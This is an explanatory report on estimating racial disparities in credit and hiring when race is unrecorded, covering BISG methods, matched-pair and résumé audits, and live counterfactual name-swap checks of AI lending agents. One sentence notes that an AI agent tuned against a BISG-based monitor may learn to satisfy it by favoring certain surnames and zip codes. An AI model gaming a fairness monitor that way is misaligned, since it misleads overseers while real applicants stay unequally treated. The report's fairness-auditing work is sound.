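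| Lender | True gap | Threshold | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Approves 80 percent of white and 60 percent of Black applicants in both | 20 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Approves 70 percent of white and 80 percent of Black applicants in the rich neighborhood, 20 and 30 percent in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18 | 115 |

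With the first lender, the threshold method labels all 100 people in the rich neighborhood white and all 100 in the poor one Black, so it estimates approval rates of 100 percent for white applicants and 0 percent for Black applicants. The true rates are 70 and 30 percent. The method counts the 30 Black applicants who got loans as white and the 30 white applicants who were denied loans as Black, and both mistakes widen the estimated gap.

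A stricter cutoff doesn't solve this problem. In the CFPB's mortgage data, a cutoff of 80 percent would have missed 61 percent of the applicants who reported being Black. Those it identified would mostly have had distinctive surnames or lived in heavily Black areas, and they may fare differently from other Black applicants. Chen and colleagues found that on real mortgage data, using a cutoff usually exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff chosen.

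Weighting gets the first lender exactly right. It works when race makes no difference to the decision among people with the same proxy information, here the same neighborhood. Otherwise, the error in the estimated approval rate for a group u is:

error = −E[Cov(member of u, approved | Z)] / P(u)

Z is the proxy information and P(u) is the group's share of applicants. The covariance measures how group membership varies with approval among people with the same proxy information. For Black applicants to the second lender, it is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.2), or −0.042, in each neighborhood. Dividing by their share of applicants, 0.5, gives an error of 8.4 percentage points, so the estimated approval rate is 68.4 percent, while the true rate is 60 percent.

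This error is serious for enforcement because federal regulators now look only for disparate treatment, and weighting can greatly understate it. The second lender treats people differently by race in both neighborhoods, which is disparate treatment, but weighting shrinks the gap from 20 points to 3. Weighting correctly measures the gap at the first lender, where a neutral rule has a large disparate impact.

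Regression has the opposite strengths. The second lender approves 74 percent of applicants in the rich neighborhood, where 30 percent are Black, and 66 percent in the poor one, where 70 percent are Black. The approval rate falls 8 points as the Black share rises 40 points, so extrapolating from 0 to 100 percent Black gives the correct gap of 20 points. But regression attributes any effect of the neighborhood itself to race. For the first lender, that produces an impossible gap of 250 points. In real data the mistake is usually smaller and harder to notice.

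### What names and addresses leave open

An analyst who knew which kind of lender this was could choose the right method, but the approval rates in each neighborhood aren't enough to identify it. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that this problem is general. When one dataset has decisions and proxies, another has proxies and race, and none has decisions and race together, many different values of the true gap fit both datasets equally well, except in special cases.

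The range of possible gaps is wide for the second lender. In the rich neighborhood, 70 white and 30 Black people applied, and the lender approved 74 of them. Between 44 and 70 of those approved could be white. In the poor neighborhood it approved 66 people, of whom between 0 and 30 could be white. Across the town, the lender might have approved 100 white and 40 Black applicants, or 44 white and 96 Black. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 60 points in favor of white applicants to 52 points in favor of Black applicants. More applicants would not narrow this range if the rates stayed the same.

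For the first lender, though, the range shrinks to a single value. It approved everyone in one neighborhood and nobody in the other, so the gap must be 40 points. Kallus and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range, and narrowing it with better proxies or openly stated assumptions. Barring chance error in the data, a range that excludes zero means there is a disparity. If the range includes zero, a single number from BISG depends on an assumption that no one can confirm from the data.

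### Errors in both directions

Mislabeling by itself tends to make groups look more alike. Suppose a lender denies 40 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white ones. If 75 of every 100 people a program labels Black are Black and 25 are white, the group's denial rate is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20, or 35 percent. If 10 of every 100 people it labels white are Black and 90 are white, that group's denial rate is 22 percent. The measured gap is therefore 13 points instead of 20.

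Xin and colleagues proved a general version of this for regressions that use the labels as if they were true:

estimated effect for group j = Σₖ (nₖⱼ × βₖ) / nⱼ

Here βₖ is the true effect for group k, nₖⱼ is the number of people from group k whom the program labels j, and nⱼ is the total number it labels j. The formula covers only the effect of mixing, not any link between the mislabeling and the outcome.

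They then tested the effect on 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina who had reported their race. They assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. By reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but when the researchers ran the regression on labels from BIFSG, the gap was $3.42.

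The gap grew because the labeling errors were systematic. The program more often labels people Black if they live in heavily Black zip codes, where premiums were also higher. Controlling for age, sex and local economic conditions reduced both gaps, but the gap by label was still larger, at $2.27 compared with a true gap of $1.74. Without those controls, the gap by label was smaller than the true gap for Asian and Hispanic voters. The design probably exaggerates the role of location, since only age, sex and zip code could affect a voter's premium. The pattern might be weaker for a lender that also looks at income and debt.

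Greenwald and colleagues found an error in the other direction. They studied small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace. They found LinkedIn photographs of about 12,000 applicants, which software and then human reviewers used to classify each applicant as Black or not. By this measure, lenders approved Black applicants 2.3 percentage points less often than others. Using BISG instead gave a gap of only 1.3 points, an underestimate of 43 percent.

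Photographs show how others are likely to see a person, which may differ from how the person identifies. The researchers checked them against the race reported by some borrowers in the Paycheck Protection Program, the government's pandemic loan program for small businesses. The correlation with reported race was 0.87 for the photographs and far lower for BISG. Of the borrowers who were Black by their own report or by BISG, only 26 percent were Black by both. The applicants with photographs were a small and unusual sample, though, and the 2.3 points don't account for differences in credit risk.

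BISG was most likely to miss Black borrowers who had advanced degrees or lived in richer areas, and it often counted non-Black borrowers in poorer, heavily Black areas as Black. A lender can exploit both errors, because every loan to someone BISG rates as likely to be Black counts in the lender's favor, whatever that person's race. Greenwald and colleagues simulated a lender that had to equalize approval rates between Black and other applicants, as estimated with BISG. The lender closed the estimated gap completely, but its true approval rates were still 7.2 percent for Black applicants and 8.2 percent for others.

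This matters more for software than for loan officers. If a lender tunes an AI agent until a BISG-based monitor stops raising alarms, the agent may simply learn to approve people with certain surnames and zip codes.

### Repairs and what they assume

The best-known fix for the error in weighting is BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), designed by McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024). It uses surnames to infer race, on the assumption that they have no other connection with the outcome. If approval rates among people in the same area with similar records vary with how often their surname belongs to a Black person, BIRDiE attributes the difference to race. On North Carolina voter data, it reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent.

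BIRDiE assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and have the same recorded characteristics. This is doubtful for a lending agent that reads names, though it may be reasonable for an official reading a tax return. If the agent marks down applicants called García but not Hispanic applicants called Miller, the surname affects the decision directly, and BIRDiE can misestimate the gap for Hispanic applicants as a whole. The assumption can also fail if one census category contains groups with different surnames and different finances, such as Hmong and Japanese Americans.

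Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, offer a simpler repair, which is the regression method with its conditions spelled out. The model is:

P(approved | Z) = Σᵣ P(r | Z) × βᵣ

Here βᵣ is the true approval rate for group r. The regression recovers it if two main conditions hold. First, the probabilities must be calibrated, so that 67 percent of applicants with a 67 percent estimate belong to the group. Second, surname and address may affect approval only through race. The second condition is stricter than BIRDiE's because it also covers address, and the first lender in the table violates it.

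One test used 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. When applicants were grouped by reported race, the approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9 percent of the rate for white applicants. Weighting with the area's ordinary racial mix gave a ratio that was typically off by 10.6 percentage points, making the two groups' approval rates look closer than they were. Regression with a racial mix adjusted for applicants' incomes was off by 2.2 points.

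Part of this improvement came from adjusting the racial mix for income rather than from the regression. The Los Angeles area is 45 percent Hispanic and 28 percent white, but the mortgage applicants were 17 percent Hispanic and 42 percent white. The adjustment moved the starting figures closer to those of the applicants. But using the applicants' exact racial mix gave less accurate results than using the adjusted one, which suggests that some errors happened to cancel out.

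The test was also easier than real life. Public mortgage data have no surnames, so the researchers generated them at random from each applicant's race, which guaranteed that surname had no effect of its own on approval. In a separate simulation where one area's residents had an advantage or disadvantage unrelated to race, regression became less accurate than the ordinary methods once that effect reached about 30 percentage points. Using only surnames avoids this problem but makes the estimates much noisier. All three researchers work at Stratyfy, which sells credit software, so an independent test on real surnames would be useful.

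Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues improve the race estimates by also using the outcome under study and local records in which race is known. If most of the people a lender denies in an area are Black, a denial there raises the estimated chance that an applicant is Black. This improved disparity estimates on home-loan and voter data, but it requires a sample with known race, which a car lender usually lacks. A bank that also makes mortgages could use its mortgage records, but its mortgage applicants may differ from its car-loan applicants.

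### What a live monitor can do with a guess

A live monitor can estimate the gap by adding each applicant's race probabilities to a running total. Meta, for example, has used BISG this way to measure who sees its housing advertisements. The estimate requires more decisions than it would if race were known. In the CFPB's test, the correlation between estimated and reported race was 0.70 for Black applicants, so even a valid regression would need about twice as many decisions (1/0.70²). For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the correlation was 0.06, so it would need nearly 300 times as many.

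Waiting longer reduces chance error but not the error from mislabeling applicants' race. The running total can also move when the agent hasn't changed. If the lender signs up dealers in a different part of the state, the racial mix of its applicants may no longer match the census figures behind BISG, and the estimated gap may widen or narrow for that reason alone. A lender should check where new applicants come from before concluding that the agent has changed.

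A guess about race is not enough to justify an alarm about one person. For the woman with the car loan, the monitor would estimate a 67 percent chance that she is Black, which is probably too high. Even if she were known to be Black, this would not show that the agent denied her because of it. Judging her denial requires comparing her with similar applicants, which the monitor can do without guessing anyone's race. Using the outcome to improve the guess, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues do, would make an individual alarm circular, because the denial would become part of the evidence about her race.

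### Legal and privacy risks

Regulation B bars lenders from asking about race, but a lender that estimates race after its decisions, to test for compliance, is doing what regulators have done. Estimating it before the decision is riskier. Chen and colleagues note that lenders may not use estimated race in the decision itself. If a monitor holds back a denial because the applicant is probably Black, a white applicant whose denial was not held back could complain of disparate treatment. The lender could face the same complaint if the agent can read the estimate, even if the agent ignores it.

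A lender can lower this risk by computing the probabilities on a separate system after each decision is final and giving only the totals to the people who manage the agent. The monitor that holds back individual denials should not have access to the probabilities. This prevents the lender from prioritizing files by race, which it probably could not lawfully do anyway.

The privacy problem remains even if the lender never misuses the estimates. The lender would have a file that assigns a race to every customer, often wrongly and without the customer's knowledge. Someone who stole the file could use it to target people by ethnicity. If the lender deletes each person's probabilities after adding them to the total, there is less to steal. But an auditor who doubts the total will need the names and addresses to recompute it.

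### Better sources than guessing

The simplest alternative is to ask people. According to Chen and colleagues, lenders may invite applicants to report their race voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance and won't affect the decision. But many people won't answer. Greenwald and colleagues found that borrowers had reported their race on only about 934,000 of the 4.8 million first loans that businesses took from the Paycheck Protection Program before late February 2021, or one in five. People who distrust lenders may be the least willing to answer, and they may also have been treated worst. Still, even partial answers would let a lender check how well BISG works on its own applicants.

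A law requiring lenders to collect data on race would produce fuller records. Congress ordered this for small-business loans in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, and the CFPB issued a final rule in March 2023, over opposition from banks. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that if regulators judged lenders by borrowers' actual race instead of BISG, more loans would go to Black borrowers. But they estimate that loans would also shift toward richer and better-educated areas, because lenders would lose the reason BISG gives them to favor poorer, heavily Black areas.

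A third party could also hold the data. Xin and colleagues point to work for the UK government on trusted intermediaries, which would keep people's demographic details and let companies test their systems without seeing those details. Applicants would report their race to the intermediary, the lender would send its decisions, and the intermediary would return only each group's approval rate. This would remove the errors from guessing, if enough applicants trusted the intermediary with their answers.

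Encryption could reduce the trust required. In one scheme, an applicant's phone records 1 if she is Black and 0 if she isn't, then splits that number into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. If she is Black, it might send 5,814 to the lender and −5,813 to a nonprofit. Neither organization can learn her race from its number alone. At the end of the month, each organization adds up its numbers for approved applicants. Adding the two totals gives the number of approved applicants who are Black. In 2019, Chen and colleagues cited the lack of secure methods for measuring disparities with encrypted data as a reason analysts still had to guess race.

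With any of these sources, a live monitor that published the exact number of Black applicants after every decision would reveal whether the latest applicant was Black, because anyone could subtract the previous number. To prevent this, the intermediary would have to release totals in batches or add a little random noise to them. Small groups would need larger batches or more noise.

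## What did matched-pair tests of people and firms show about single decisions?

In a matched-pair test, two people who differ in race or sex but claim the same income, debts and plans visit the same landlord or lender, and each records what happened. To test employers, researchers can send résumés of equal quality under different names. The investigator chooses each applicant's race, so nobody has to guess it, and sets up the comparison that a bank examiner has to find in old files.

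### Testers in housing and lending

HUD has commissioned a national study of this kind about once a decade since 1977. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes the fourth, which consisted of more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and similar age asked about the same advertised home. Both claimed finances that clearly qualified them for it.

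Agents seldom refused to meet the minority tester, but they often offered less. Black renters heard of 11.4 percent fewer homes than their white partners, and agents showed Black buyers 17.7 percent fewer. The study found no significant overall difference for Hispanic buyers. It probably understates discrimination, because other research suggests that marginally qualified testers encounter more of it.

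Lending is harder to test. *All Other Things Being Equal* (Turner, Freiberg and colleagues, 2002) reports on about 250 pairs of testers who visited mortgage lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago. The testers posed as first-time buyers and asked how much they could borrow. The minority tester in each pair had slightly better finances. In one test, a white woman and a Black woman saw the same Los Angeles loan officer two days apart. He estimated that the white woman could borrow $332,500 and the Black woman $237,500, and he gave only the white woman an application package.

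The testers inquired about mortgages but didn't apply for them, so these tests can't show whether a lender approves or denies similar applicants. The testers had instructions never to give a social security number or authorize a credit check, because the check would have revealed their real debts and spoiled the match. A false statement on a mortgage application can also be a federal crime. The tests do cover people who give up before applying and so leave no file for an examiner to read.

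In 2023 the CFPB and the Justice Department tested small-business lending in the same way. The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) describes 50 pairs of Black and white testers who visited branches of 23 lenders in Virginia and New York. Bank staff gave the Black testers less encouragement to apply and more often brought up products they hadn't asked for, such as credit cards. Staff expressed interest in lending to 40 percent of white testers and 23 percent of Black testers, according to *CFPB Study Confirms Advocates’ Findings*, a summary by the community-lending advocacy group NCRC. The CFPB warned against applying the findings to specific lenders, each of which received only about two pairs.

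### Why one pair proves little

An office can treat two identical people differently for reasons unrelated to race. Suppose a lender's staff follow up with 60 percent of the people who inquire, chosen at random. Two identical testers will then get different results 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and in half of those cases only the white tester will hear back. A single test would look like evidence of discrimination at about a quarter of fair lenders like this one.

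The mortgage tests found a lot of this inconsistency. In Los Angeles, lenders quoted the white tester a loan at least 5 percent larger in 33 percent of the Black/white pairs, and the Black tester a larger loan in 26 percent. The gap was much wider in Chicago's Hispanic/white tests, where the white tester got the larger quote in 52 percent of pairs and the Hispanic tester in 19 percent.

The gross measure is the share of pairs in which the white tester did better. The net measure is that share minus the share in which the minority tester did better. In the Los Angeles example, the gross measure is 33 percent and the net measure is about 7 points. Turner, Santos and colleagues preferred the net measure for housing because 25 years of research suggested that much of the gross measure was random. But the net measure is too low if some agents really do favor minority customers, because it subtracts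 those cases as though they were chance.

The usual significance test for matched pairs is the sign test, which ignores pairs with equal results. If race makes no difference, each remaining pair is as likely to favor one tester as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose n pairs differ and b of them, more than half, favor the same group. The probability of a split at least that uneven is:

p = 2 × [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

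C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b pairs from n. The counts below, out of 79 pairs, reproduce the percentages and p-values that Turner and colleagues published for Black/white mortgage tests in Chicago:

| What the lender did | Pairs favoring the white tester | Pairs favoring the Black tester | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed specific loans | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Exchanged financial details | 14 | 7 | 0.19 |
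| Followed up after the visit | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

A split of 5 to 0 gives p = 2 × 1/32, or 0.06. A single differing pair gives p = 1, whichever tester did better. The smallest split that gives p below 0.05 is 6 to 0. Only 11 of the 79 pairs differed in follow-up. At that rate, an investigator would have to send about 43 pairs to one branch to get six that differed, and the branch would notice. The researchers had excluded lenders with fewer than 90 applications a year, partly because even two similar visits close together might look suspicious there.

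The p-values therefore describe Chicago's larger lenders as a group. Each also covers only one kind of treatment, and a visit involves many. In Los Angeles, minority testers did worse on some measures, but Turner, Godfrey and Ross's *Other Things Being Equal*, an academic version of the study, found that the overall pattern did not differ statistically from equal treatment.

One pair can still justify an investigation. Bank examiners can start a case from two files and ask the bank to explain the difference, but a tester can't ask the loan officer why his two estimates were $95,000 apart without revealing the test. Lenders often explain such differences by saying that the testers saw different employees. In about half of the mortgage tests, both testers happened to see the same loan officer, and the overall patterns in those tests were essentially the same as in the others.

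### Are the two applicants really alike?

In 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that matched testers may differ in ways the researchers have not controlled, such as confidence. In some hiring studies, trainers had told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States", and testers who expected rejection may have behaved differently in interviews.

Many researchers responded by switching to written applications, which let them control everything the employer saw. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four résumés to each of 1,112 job openings in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.4 percent of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.3 percent of those with Black-sounding names.

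Heckman and Siegelman had another criticism that applies even to identical résumés. Employers also care about abilities that a résumé doesn't show, and those abilities may vary more in one group than in the other. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets out the problem with a model that can be written as:

P(callback) = Φ[(x + γ − c) / σ]

Here x is the value of the résumé, c is the employer's minimum standard and σ is the spread of the unseen abilities. γ is the penalty for being Black, which is negative if the employer discriminates and zero for white applicants. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve.

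Suppose an employer doesn't discriminate, the callback threshold c is 100, and the standard deviation σ of unseen ability is 10 for white applicants and 8 for Black applicants. If every résumé is worth 90, applicants need unusually strong unseen abilities to reach 100, which are more common among white applicants because their spread is wider. The employer calls back 16 percent of white applicants and 11 percent of Black applicants. If every résumé is worth 110, the rates are 84 and 89 percent, and the same employer seems to favor Black applicants.

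Neumark's solution is to send résumés of varying quality. A wider spread of unseen abilities makes each visible qualification matter less, because the model divides the qualification's value by σ. In the example, a qualification's effect inside the brackets should be 10/8, or 1.25, times as large for Black applicants as for white ones. An analyst who estimates this ratio can work out the relative spreads and then γ. The method assumes that employers value a qualification equally in both groups, that unseen abilities follow a bell curve and that employers apply a minimum standard. If the résumés vary in several qualifications, the analyst can partly check the first assumption, since each qualification should give the same ratio.

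In the Boston and Chicago experiment, better résumés raised callback rates from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white applicants but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black applicants. Employers may have expected Black applicants' unseen abilities to vary more, or they may have given Black applicants less credit for the same achievements, which would itself be discrimination. Neumark's method assumes that employers did not give Black applicants less credit.

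This criticism weakens research on employers' motives more than it weakens a legal case. Neumark notes that employers are not allowed to rely on assumed average differences between races. An employer who turns down a Black applicant because of an assumed difference in spread is also judging her by her race. Neumark, however, regards this effect as mostly a product of the experiment's design.

### What a name tells an employer

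A distinctively Black name may also suggest something about the applicant's parents, such as their income or education. If an employer would be just as reluctant to call a white applicant whose name suggested a poor family, the experiment measures class bias as well as racial bias. A researcher could test this by choosing names associated with richer and poorer families within each race.

Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, answer the objection on legal grounds. They expect that courts would treat using such names in hiring as a pretext for discrimination, even if employers used them only to infer family background. That answer may be enough for a regulator, but a social scientist still wouldn't know why the employer reacted to the name.

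A name can also be too weak a signal of race. In the 2012 housing study, some coders judged each tester's race from name and voice, and others also saw a photograph. Minority testers whose race was easy to identify faced more discrimination than those whom people might take for white. A test with ambiguous names would probably underestimate how much employers discriminate against someone they know to be Black.

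### Ten applications to one job

Most résumé experiments measure average discrimination across a labor market. In a 2021 *Econometrica* paper, Kline and Walters reanalyzed three earlier experiments to find out whether a regulator could identify a particular job at which the employer discriminates, using only a few applications.

In their model, each job has one callback probability for white applicants, p_w, and another for Black applicants, p_b. Every application is a separate toss of a weighted coin. The job discriminates if p_w and p_b differ. If it receives L_w white and L_b Black applications, the probability of c_w and c_b callbacks is:

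C(L_w, c_w) × p_w^c_w × (1 − p_w)^(L_w − c_w) × C(L_b, c_b) × p_b^c_b × (1 − p_b)^(L_b − c_b)

The model would be wrong if employers called the first good applicant and ignored the rest. Kline and Walters checked for this and found no sign that the racial mix of the other résumés affected an applicant's chances. In an experiment in Mexico City that sent eight applications to each job, the order of the applications had no detectable effect either. Kline and Walters suspect that the model would work less well with many more applications.

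Four applications are far too few to estimate p_w and p_b for one job. Kline and Walters therefore combine a job's own callbacks with what the whole experiment shows about other jobs:

P(discriminates | callbacks) = P(callbacks | discriminates) × P(discriminates) / P(callbacks)

Suppose employers discriminate when filling 1,700 of 10,000 jobs, and for 8 percent of those jobs they call both of two white applicants and neither of two Black applicants. Suppose the same result occurs by chance for 1 percent of the other 8,300 jobs. Then 136 jobs with this result involve discrimination and 83 do not, so a job with this result has a 62 percent chance of involving discrimination.

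The numbers in this example are invented, but Kline and Walters got the same 62 percent from a simple model of a real experiment, in which John Nunley and colleagues sent applications from fictitious recent graduates to 2,305 jobs. In the model, about 17 percent of jobs discriminate, and at those jobs a white applicant's odds of a callback are more than 50 times a Black applicant's. A more flexible analysis of the same data found that at least 85 percent of jobs with this record discriminate. The difference between 62 and 85 percent shows how much a conclusion about one employer depends on assumptions about all the others.

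In the Mexico City experiment, employers called back women somewhat more often than men overall, but Kline and Walters estimated that at least 19 percent of jobs discriminated against men and at least 9 percent against women. Much of this discrimination would cancel out in an average, because it runs in opposite directions.

A regulator also has to decide how sure to be before investigating. Kline and Walters considered a rule that investigates when the probability of discrimination exceeds 80 percent. For 10,000 jobs, 17 percent of which discriminate, their estimates imply:

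| Applications to each job | Discriminating jobs found, out of 1,700 | Other jobs wrongly accused, out of 8,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white, 2 Black | Almost none | Almost none |
| 5 white, 5 Black | About 128 | Fewer than 17 |
| 5 weaker white, 5 stronger Black | About 170 | Fewer than 17 |

With ten applications, nearly nine in ten accusations would be correct, but the regulator would miss more than 90 percent of the discriminating jobs, so passing the test would be little evidence that an employer was fair. With only four applications, a regulator using an ordinary significance test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate could catch more of these jobs, but most of the accusations would be wrong because fair employers greatly outnumber discriminating ones.

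These figures assume that the regulator knows how callback rates are distributed across jobs. Kline and Walters also considered a cautious regulator who knows only what the earlier experiment can establish and prepares for the worst case. That regulator would raise the threshold from 80 to 83 percent and investigate only slightly fewer jobs. Kline and Walters concluded that regulators could monitor individual employers, "perhaps in real time". Their conclusion seems reasonable if the aim is to find some of the worst offenders.

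### From the employer to the rejected applicant

Even proof that hiring for a job is discriminatory doesn't show whether a particular applicant was discriminated against. Kline and Walters define discrimination by a job's callback probabilities, so a job can count as discriminatory before any applicant has been wronged. But a court usually asks whether one plaintiff suffered discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes the same difficulty, that the evidence is statistical but the law requires a concrete decision and a defendant.

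Suppose an employer calls back 50 percent of white applicants and 10 percent of equally qualified Black applicants, and never prefers someone for being Black. Of every 100 Black applicants, the employer rejects 90 and would have called back 40 of those if they had been white. A rejected Black applicant therefore has a 44 percent chance (40 in 90) of having lost the callback because of her race. The employer is discriminating, but any one rejected applicant would probably have been rejected even if she were white. More test applications would give better estimates of the two callback rates, but they would not show which 40 of the 90 lost a callback because of their race.

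### A few companies account for much of the gap

A large company advertises many jobs, so researchers can send it far more applications than they could send for a single job. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers, or about 770 per company. Giving an applicant a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact from the employer by 2.1 percentage points.

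The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was not significant, although some companies favored men and others favored women. This gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

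Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. Their method limits the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent, so about one of the 23 could be innocent. Each finding is about a whole company, and some of its hiring managers may treat everyone alike. Still, the list gives a regulator with few investigators a much better place to start than the market average does.

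Judging a company partly by the behavior of others can reverse the direction of its estimated gap. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), a follow-up that grades individual companies, includes one whose own gap was −0.19, meaning that it had contacted applicants with Black names somewhat more often. The standard error was 0.22, so that gap could easily have been due to chance. Taking the other companies into account changed the estimate to a gap of 0.10 against Black applicants, with a range of 0.01 to 0.22. This may well be the best estimate, but the company could fairly object that the evidence against it came from other employers.

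## Can one decision by an AI agent be tested as it is made?

Unlike a loan officer, an AI agent can judge the same application afresh with a different name on it. Most agents run on language models, programs that read and write text and keep no memory of an earlier run unless someone supplies it. An engineer can save everything the agent saw, change the applicant's name and run the agent again at once. The real application and the copy then form a matched pair that differs only in the name.

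### A live check, step by step

Suppose the agent has just denied the woman's car loan and the letter hasn't gone out. A live check could work like this:

1. The monitor copies the case, including her application, her bank statements, the agent's instructions and the result of every lookup the agent made.
2. It changes only the signal of race or sex in one copy, usually the name and pronouns. In a control copy, it makes a harmless change, such as rewording a sentence.
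3. It runs the agent several times on the original and on each copy.
4. It compares how often the agent approves each version.
5. If the name changes the approval rate by more than chance and rewording can explain, the monitor holds the letter and sends the file to a loan officer. Otherwise the letter goes out.

The reruns have to use the saved lookups, or the agent might request her credit report dozens of times. The altered copies also need to be checked to make sure they still mean the same thing. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), a study of software that grades call-center workers, used a second model to check that each altered transcript kept its meaning. It discarded any that didn't and tried again up to three times.

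The extra runs are cheap if the file is short. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) put the cost of 1,080 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, at about $2.20. At that price, 20 runs each of the original, the altered copy and the control cost 12 cents. A file with months of bank statements might be 20 times as long as the short profiles in that test, which would raise the cost to about $2.40. A lender that tests 25 denials a day would pay about $60, probably less than it would pay loan officers to reread the files.

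### How many reruns are enough?

As with two human testers, a changed decision, or flip, may have nothing to do with the name. If the agent approves files like hers 40 percent of the time whatever the name, a monitor that ran the altered copy once would see a flip in 40 percent of these denials and hold them, even though the agent was fair.

Engineers can reduce this randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word. But when Morla and colleagues sent one model the same request three times at temperature zero, they got two different decisions. They attribute this to how the hardware groups requests and rounds numbers.

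The monitor therefore has to estimate two approval probabilities, and the formula for comparing approval rates between groups applies, with runs in place of applicants. To tell a 50 percent chance of approval from a 45 percent chance, it needs 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 runs of each version. The table uses the same 80 percent power and 5 percent false-alarm rate as before, and leaves out the control copy:

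| Chance of approval under the two names | Runs of each version | Total calls | Cost, short file | Cost, file 20 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 45 percent | 1,560 | 3,120 | $6.40 | $127 |
| 50 and 40 percent | 385 | 770 | $1.60 | $31 |
| 50 and 30 percent | 90 | 180 | $0.37 | $7 |
| 70 and 30 percent | 21 | 42 | $0.09 | $1.70 |

With 20 runs of each version, the check can reliably detect only a gap of about 40 percentage points. A lender that checks 25 denials a day will also get about one false alarm a day from a fair agent.

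Even proof of a 5-point shift would be weak evidence that the woman's name caused her own denial, just as an employer's callback rates are weak evidence of why it rejected any one applicant. If the agent would deny her loan 55 times in 100 under her own name and 50 times under the other, the name accounts for only 9 percent of the denials under her own name.

A monitor can sometimes avoid the reruns by reading the model's probabilities. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that measures based on these probabilities are far more sensitive than the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. They point out that a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent is a real change that the flip rate would miss. But if an agent reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of "yes" depends on what it wrote in that run, so the monitor still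 needs several runs.

### Sensitivity to wording

More reruns don't help if the model reacts to any change in the text. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the swaps gave no evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

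They then reanalyzed a published study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after comparison with harmless edits. But their method can detect bias, since it found a clear gender effect when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on ten kinds of decision, including lending. Changing names that suggested race or gender, or other demographic details, flipped 2.2 percent of decisions on average, while changing punctuation or replacing one word with a synonym flipped about 5 percent. But each model was tested on only about 100 pairs that differed in demographic details, so the study could easily have missed a bias of a few percentage points.

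This is why the live check needs a control copy, which should have about as many changed words as the altered copy. It also needs several names for each group, since the model may react to one particular name. Testing four names and four rewordings will reveal more than running a single name many times.

A lender can also limit the model's role in the decision. Basu and Chakraborty had models extract the facts of each case into a fixed form, and a simple program then made the decision. Flips fell for seven of nine models, but for GPT-5.2 the rate rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percent, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. In such a system, the monitor can check whether the extracted facts change when the name does.

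### What AgentFairBench found

Trying several names makes it easy to misread the statistics, as Morla and colleagues found in their own work. In their benchmark, AgentFairBench, models decide invented cases in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each case has six versions, with names that suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the typical difference between two runs of the same case. The result was about 2.4, which they read as substantial disparity.

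But the highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at most x. The average range of k scores is then:

E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

The expression in brackets is the probability that x falls between the lowest and highest scores, and adding it up over all values of x gives the average range, which is the distance between those two scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average range is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six. A fair model will therefore produce a ratio of about 2.25, so nearly all of the original ratio of 2.4 came from the method.

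Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If an agent approves a file with probability p, whatever name is on it, the probability that six runs don't all agree is 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶. For p = 0.1 this is 47 percent, compared with 18 percent for two runs. A monitor that ran each file under six names and flagged any disagreement would flag nearly half of such files from a fair agent.

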